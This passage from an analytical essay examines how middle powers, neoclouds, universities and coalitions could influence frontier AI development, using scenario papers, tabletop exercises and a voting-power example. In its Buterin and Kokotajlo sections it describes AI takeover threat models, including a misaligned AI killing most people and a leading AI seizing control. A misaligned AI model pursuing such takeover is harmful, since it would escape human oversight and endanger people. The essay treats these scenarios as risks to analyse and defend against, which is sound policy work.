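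Governments have more freedom, but most of them rely on American chips and models. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), lists the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea among powers hoping for an advantage in some part of the industry, such as data centres, energy or talent. CFR is unsure whether national control over AI is more than a "pipe dream" for them if developing models continues to take enormous amounts of energy, compute and money.

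These holders also have no way to make a common decision. The "rest of the world" category has no governing body, and its members include neoclouds competing for the same tenants and governments competing for the same data centres.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about whole countries. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development, and that the contest between countries depends only on how good each one's best AI is at AI research. Better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, so the leader pulls further ahead until it can overpower everyone else. The superpowers therefore race until one of them dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war while it still can.

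In this model, middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it on their own. Amadori and colleagues consider two partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the superpowers by cutting off chips or chipmaking machines, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but rivals might reasonably doubt the threat, because it would be hard to define which step in AI research justified an attack and the threat could not start small and grow.

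That leaves a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a major war, and then respect its ally's independence although nothing forces it to. The ally cannot control any of these outcomes. If, for illustration, each had a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed only 24 per cent of the time.

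The conclusion follows largely from the assumption that one factor decides everything. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off before AI can automate its own research. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) includes such plateaus among five scenarios written for policymakers. If AI progressed more slowly, factories, energy, customers and ordinary diplomacy, which many countries have, would matter more.

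A superpower has time to replace Dutch machines and Korean memory if the race takes ten years, but not if it takes two or three, as in *AI 2027*. Even in a short race, a cut-off might fail to stop the superpowers, because they could continue with the chips they already had. But the faster progress is, the weaker the argument that they could wait for their own factories.

### The case for treating them as active

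A passive model assumes that small holders will keep behaving as they do now, but governments sometimes change policy suddenly. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that other advanced economies may not behave as a two-superpower model assumes. He thinks their governments underestimate how far and how fast AI is advancing and are weakening their own positions as a result. They could become dependent on America's adversaries, or decide that they would gain from slowing AI down everywhere. On this account, a middle power can disrupt the leaders' plans by mistake, without a good strategy of its own.

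Sudden decisions by the leading countries can also change everyone else's demand for compute. SDA Bocconi Insight's *AI geopolitics* treats the US government's block on Fable 5 in June 2026 as a sign that access to a model has become a business risk. A firm that saw no reason to own chips before might now buy some as insurance. A fixed demand curve, in which buyers respond only to price, would not capture this change.

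Owners can also refuse a customer or give capacity to someone else, and the effect depends on how easily the customer can find a substitute. When Microsoft replaced OpenAI as the tenant at Narvik, the contracts changed more than access to the chips did. SpaceXAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic had a much larger effect. SpaceXAI is itself a leading developer, but CoreWeave, which is not, had a fleet more than twice the size of Colossus 1 at the end of 2025. If a large block of that fleet became available during a shortage, CoreWeave's choice of tenant could affect the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

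A lab that publishes a model's weights can have influence far out of proportion to its share of compute, because leading developers may have to cut prices or release their next model sooner. A forecast that includes only the lab's share would leave out this effect.

The case for coalitions comes partly from Amadori and colleagues, who consider middle powers weak only when they act alone. Their follow-up, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes an agreement that would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its people. No superpower would have to join at the start. The European Union has close to a fifth of world output but less than 6 per cent of the population, so it would not qualify alone. With India, which has about 18 per cent of the population, it would just meet both thresholds.

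Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider pursued dangerous research, members would jointly impose sanctions, then wider embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Members would publish the limits and penalties in advance, so that an outsider knew what to expect and could not punish one member for a joint decision. The researchers hope that joining would become more attractive as the group grew, until one superpower joined to gain an advantage over the other.

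This plan barely depends on the members' compute. Their influence comes from trade, and the 20 per cent thresholds apply to output and population. A model of compute shares could therefore show the coalition as tiny even if it were about to change what the leading developers do.

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht praises the plan's honesty about what it would take, but sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He argues that the issue is too important strategically and that standing up to foreign pressure is too easy a political win at home. Amadori and colleagues partly agree, warning that even complete economic isolation may not deter a superpower once it believes superintelligence is within reach, so the coalition would have to form early.

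Forethought, a research organisation, also looks for sources of influence other than a share of compute. It advises middle powers to build things that AI needs, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, rather than develop their own frontier AI. It also mentions the idea of putting American data centres where others could easily attack them, so that the United States could lose them if it broke a promise to share access. A country in that position would be active because of where the chips are, even if it owned and used none of them.

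Chatham House notes that the usual picture of a US-China race gives other countries "little agency". It divides the contest into three races: developing the most advanced AI, spreading AI through the economy, and finding applications for it. Smaller countries have better prospects in the last two, especially if falling investment makes cheaper open-source models more attractive. A modeller could therefore treat the same country as passive when modelling frontier training but active when modelling how hospitals and armies adopt AI.

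### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

A model that lets small holders make decisions can still underestimate them if it assumes their abilities stay fixed. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, makes this objection to the scenario's pessimistic ending, in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. He says the leading AI becomes enormously powerful in this ending while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. But the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and he argues that in such a world the second-strongest AI should be able to fit buildings with air filters, virus sensors and germ-killing lamps.

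Buterin's example is the biological attack that ends the scenario. Better air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of four, quick warnings to infected people by three, and a modest improvement in immunity by one and a half, for a combined factor of 18. An average person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring the number down to about one or less, and the outbreak would stop growing. Buterin thinks a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI already in a powerful position from attacking, though he does not claim that humans would win such a war comfortably.

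Defence would work only if physical security were run by local authorities that the leading AI did not control, the AI could not hack every country's defences at once, and it did not control information so completely that nobody tried to resist. Buterin therefore favours spreading AI widely through open models and public AI projects, while slowing the most dangerous work with a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He adds that publishing a model openly does not by itself justify speeding up frontier AI.

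His essay concerns abilities more than compute shares, but the objection applies to both. In Dean's forecast, other holders' compute grows several-fold while their share falls, but the scenario leaves out any effect of that growth on what they can do. A modeller could fix this by giving everyone else better defences each year, but they would still be passive. They would become active only if the leading AI had to change its plan because a city or a country might choose to install those defences.

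Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that one dominant AI would be dangerous and that hostility to open-source models could add to the risk. But he expected power to be too concentrated by 2030 for rivals to prepare a defence. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the American companies merge. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind the leader would lose, and said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

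He also wrote that academics or minor companies might work out in 2028 how to align an AI of human ability, but that by then it would be too late, and the leading company might undermine them with regulation and distractions. In this scenario, smaller holders would still have options, but none of their choices would affect the result.

Tom Davidson, another participant, disagreed about the six months. He thought taking over the world would require years of building physical infrastructure, so defenders who were half a year behind could still do well. He opposed merging everyone into a single AI project partly for this reason. Abram Demski doubted that more companies would help much, because even hundreds of them would train on similar data with similar methods, and their AIs might all fail in the same way. If he is right, counting independent compute holders overstates the number of independent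 players.

### Exercises that give other holders a player

Tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, can test what happens when a small holder makes its own decisions. The AI Futures Project has run one more than 30 times. It starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Between 8 and 14 people play for four hours. Every run includes cyberattacks, most end with superintelligence, and some include a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

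With so few seats, the organisers' choice of roles largely determines which holders are active. A listing for one run, *ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise*, offers the parts of Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, the US National Security Agency, *The New York Times*, the Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman (MBS) and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a smaller AI lab. A Gulf host and a smaller lab could therefore bargain, refuse and surprise the others in that run. Universities and neoclouds had no named part in the listing, though another player could have spoken for them.

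*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as cabinet members facing a simulated emergency involving AI. The exercises centre on a middle power, but they are about how its government responds to an emergency, not whether it could have changed a leading developer's plans beforehand. To learn that, the organisers would need someone to play the developer.

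A role-playing exercise can reveal options that a modeller had overlooked, but it is poor evidence of how likely they are, because whoever plays the Saudi crown prince has a strong incentive to do something interesting. It would be more informative to run the same exercise several times with that role filled and several times without it, and compare the outcomes.

### A voting example

Voting illustrates why coordination can matter more than size. Suppose three blocs hold 45, 15 and 40 per cent of the votes, and a proposal needs more than half to pass. The numbers are invented and do not represent real shares of compute.

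The Shapley–Shubik index is a common measure of voting power. If voters join a proposal one at a time, a voter's power is the fraction of all possible orders in which that voter completes the majority.

If the 40 per cent act as one bloc, any two blocs have a majority (45 + 15 = 60, 45 + 40 = 85 and 15 + 40 = 55). The second bloc to join therefore always completes the majority. Each bloc comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a third of the power, even though the largest has three times as many votes as the smallest.

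Now suppose the 40 per cent belong to many small voters who never take part. The other two blocs need each other to reach a majority, so each has half the power and the small voters have none.

The result changes again if the small voters take part but do not coordinate. If forty of them each hold 1 per cent of the votes, the bloc with 45 per cent has about 75 per cent of the power, the bloc with 15 per cent has only about 2 per cent, and the forty share the remaining 23 per cent.

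| What the 40 per cent do | Power of the 45 per cent bloc | Power of the 15 per cent bloc | Power of the 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act as one | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Never take part | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Vote separately, 1 per cent each | 75% | 2% | 23% |

The largest bloc gains most when the small voters take part separately, because it needs only six of them and can do without the middle bloc. A modeller who treats holders as "scattered" therefore has to choose whether they never act or each follow their own interests. They lack a common plan in either case, but the middle bloc's power differs greatly between the two.

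### Why compute is not a vote

The owners of more than half the world's compute have no automatic right to decide what happens to AI. A developer with 15 per cent can train a model even if the holders of the other 85 per cent all object. They would need a law, a contract or physical control of its chips to stop it.

Compute is also harder to combine than votes. Two blocs with 15 and 40 per cent of the votes have 55 per cent together, but two holders with those shares of compute may not be able to pool them because their chips are incompatible, the connections between their sites are slow, or customers have already paid for the time. Anyone using a voting model would also have to decide whether a chip's owner, user or host casts its vote.

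Some of the most influential actors hold very little compute. The Netherlands has influence because of ASML's chipmaking machines, and a researcher with one GPU might find a training method that changes what everyone else's chips can do.

Voting models are useful when a real institution makes decisions by vote, but those votes need not be allocated in proportion to compute. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, a country other than the United States or China could own a tenth of the world's chips and still start with no vote on the governing council.

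### A test for each holder and question

Whether a holder should be active depends on what the modeller wants to know. Four questions can help:

1. Can it decide? Someone must have the authority to change how the chips are used.
2. Can it coordinate in time? If the decision needs several parties, they must agree before the outcome is settled.
3. Can others replace its compute? A threat to withhold chips is weak if the user can quickly rent the same amount elsewhere.
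4. Would leaders change course? The holder's choice must alter what the leading developers or their governments do.

The last question matters most, and the other three mainly help to answer it. A holder whose compute is easy to replace can still pass if it has another kind of influence, as a lab does when it publishes a model.

A rough calculation can help with the last question. A developer has a financial reason to make a concession if:

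chance that the holder acts × loss if it does > cost of the concession

CoreWeave earns about $9.2 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, losing a one-gigawatt site for two years would cost about $18 billion in revenue. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the host country would close the site for that long, a concession that removed the risk would be worth up to $1.8 billion. The figure would be lower if the work could move to other sites or if the companies saved on electricity. It could be higher if the delay let a competitor get ahead.

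The table applies the test to several holders. The answers are judgements based on each holder's position in 2026, and some could change quickly.

| Holder and question | Can it decide? | In time? | Can others replace its compute? | Would leaders change course? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities: who trains frontier models | Each over its own cluster | Unlikely as a group | Yes, easily | No | Passive |
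| Universities: whether companies' claims are true | Yes, one team is enough | Often | Mostly irrelevant | Sometimes, after a damaging result | Active |
| Neoclouds: refusing a large tenant | Yes, but contracts and lenders limit it | Yes for one, unlikely for all | Usually; harder in a shortage | Rarely | Passive, except perhaps the largest |
| Smaller labs: who trains frontier models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little | Passive |
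| Smaller labs: publishing a strong open model | Yes | Yes | Mostly irrelevant | Possibly | Active |
| Gulf host: closing a gigawatt site | Yes | Yes | Not for two years or more | For a time | Active in a crisis |
| Coalition: withholding its own compute | Only if members commit | Doubtful | Mostly | Little | Passive |
| Coalition: trade or chip supply | Only if members commit | Doubtful | Not for years | Possibly | Active if it forms |

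Whether to model universities as passive or active depends on the question being studied, because testing an AI model takes much less compute than training one. If a university team shows that a company's safeguards fail, that finding may force the company to repair them or explain itself to a regulator. A model of compute holders could represent this influence as a yearly chance that outsiders discover a serious fault, with a higher chance when more academics have access to AI models and chips.

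Neoclouds are harder to classify. CoreWeave could hurt a large tenant by refusing to serve it during a shortage, but this is unlikely because it would cost CoreWeave too much. A law requiring every cloud company to check its customers would have much more effect, but then the player would be the government that passed it.

A Gulf host passes most of the test because one government can act quickly and nobody can replace a finished gigawatt site within months. It has the most influence over the companies at that site. The effect on the whole race may be small, since losing 5 per cent of its compute would set OpenAI back by only a few weeks. Modellers could safely ignore a delay that short in a model with yearly steps, but not in an exercise set in one tense month.

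The coalition would have the most influence if it acted, but it is also the least likely to act. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, members that adopt American or Chinese systems depend on countries that can withhold them, while members that avoid those systems may fall behind economically and militarily. Each country can see that combining resources would help, but each also has a reason to accept a good offer from Washington first. A modeller could let the coalition form with some probability and treat it as a player only in the runs where it forms.

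Faster AI progress gives countries less time to agree on anything, which favours treating them as passive. But it also gives the leading developers less time to replace a lost data centre or supplier, which strengthens any country that can act alone. Modellers of a fast scenario should therefore include fewer coalitions but focus more on single governments, such as Taiwan's or the Emirates'.

Many holders fall between the two treatments, because each is unlikely to act but there are a lot of them. Suppose six host countries each have a 5 per cent chance a year of suddenly closing or seizing a large site, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within three years is:

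1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60 per cent

The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and a war in the Gulf could affect several hosts at once. But a forecaster who correctly judged each closure improbable, and so left them all out, would miss that at least one was more likely than not. Modellers can include this risk without adding six more players. They can keep the hosts as fixed shares, remove a large site at random in some runs, and check whether the leaders would have built elsewhere if they had foreseen the loss.
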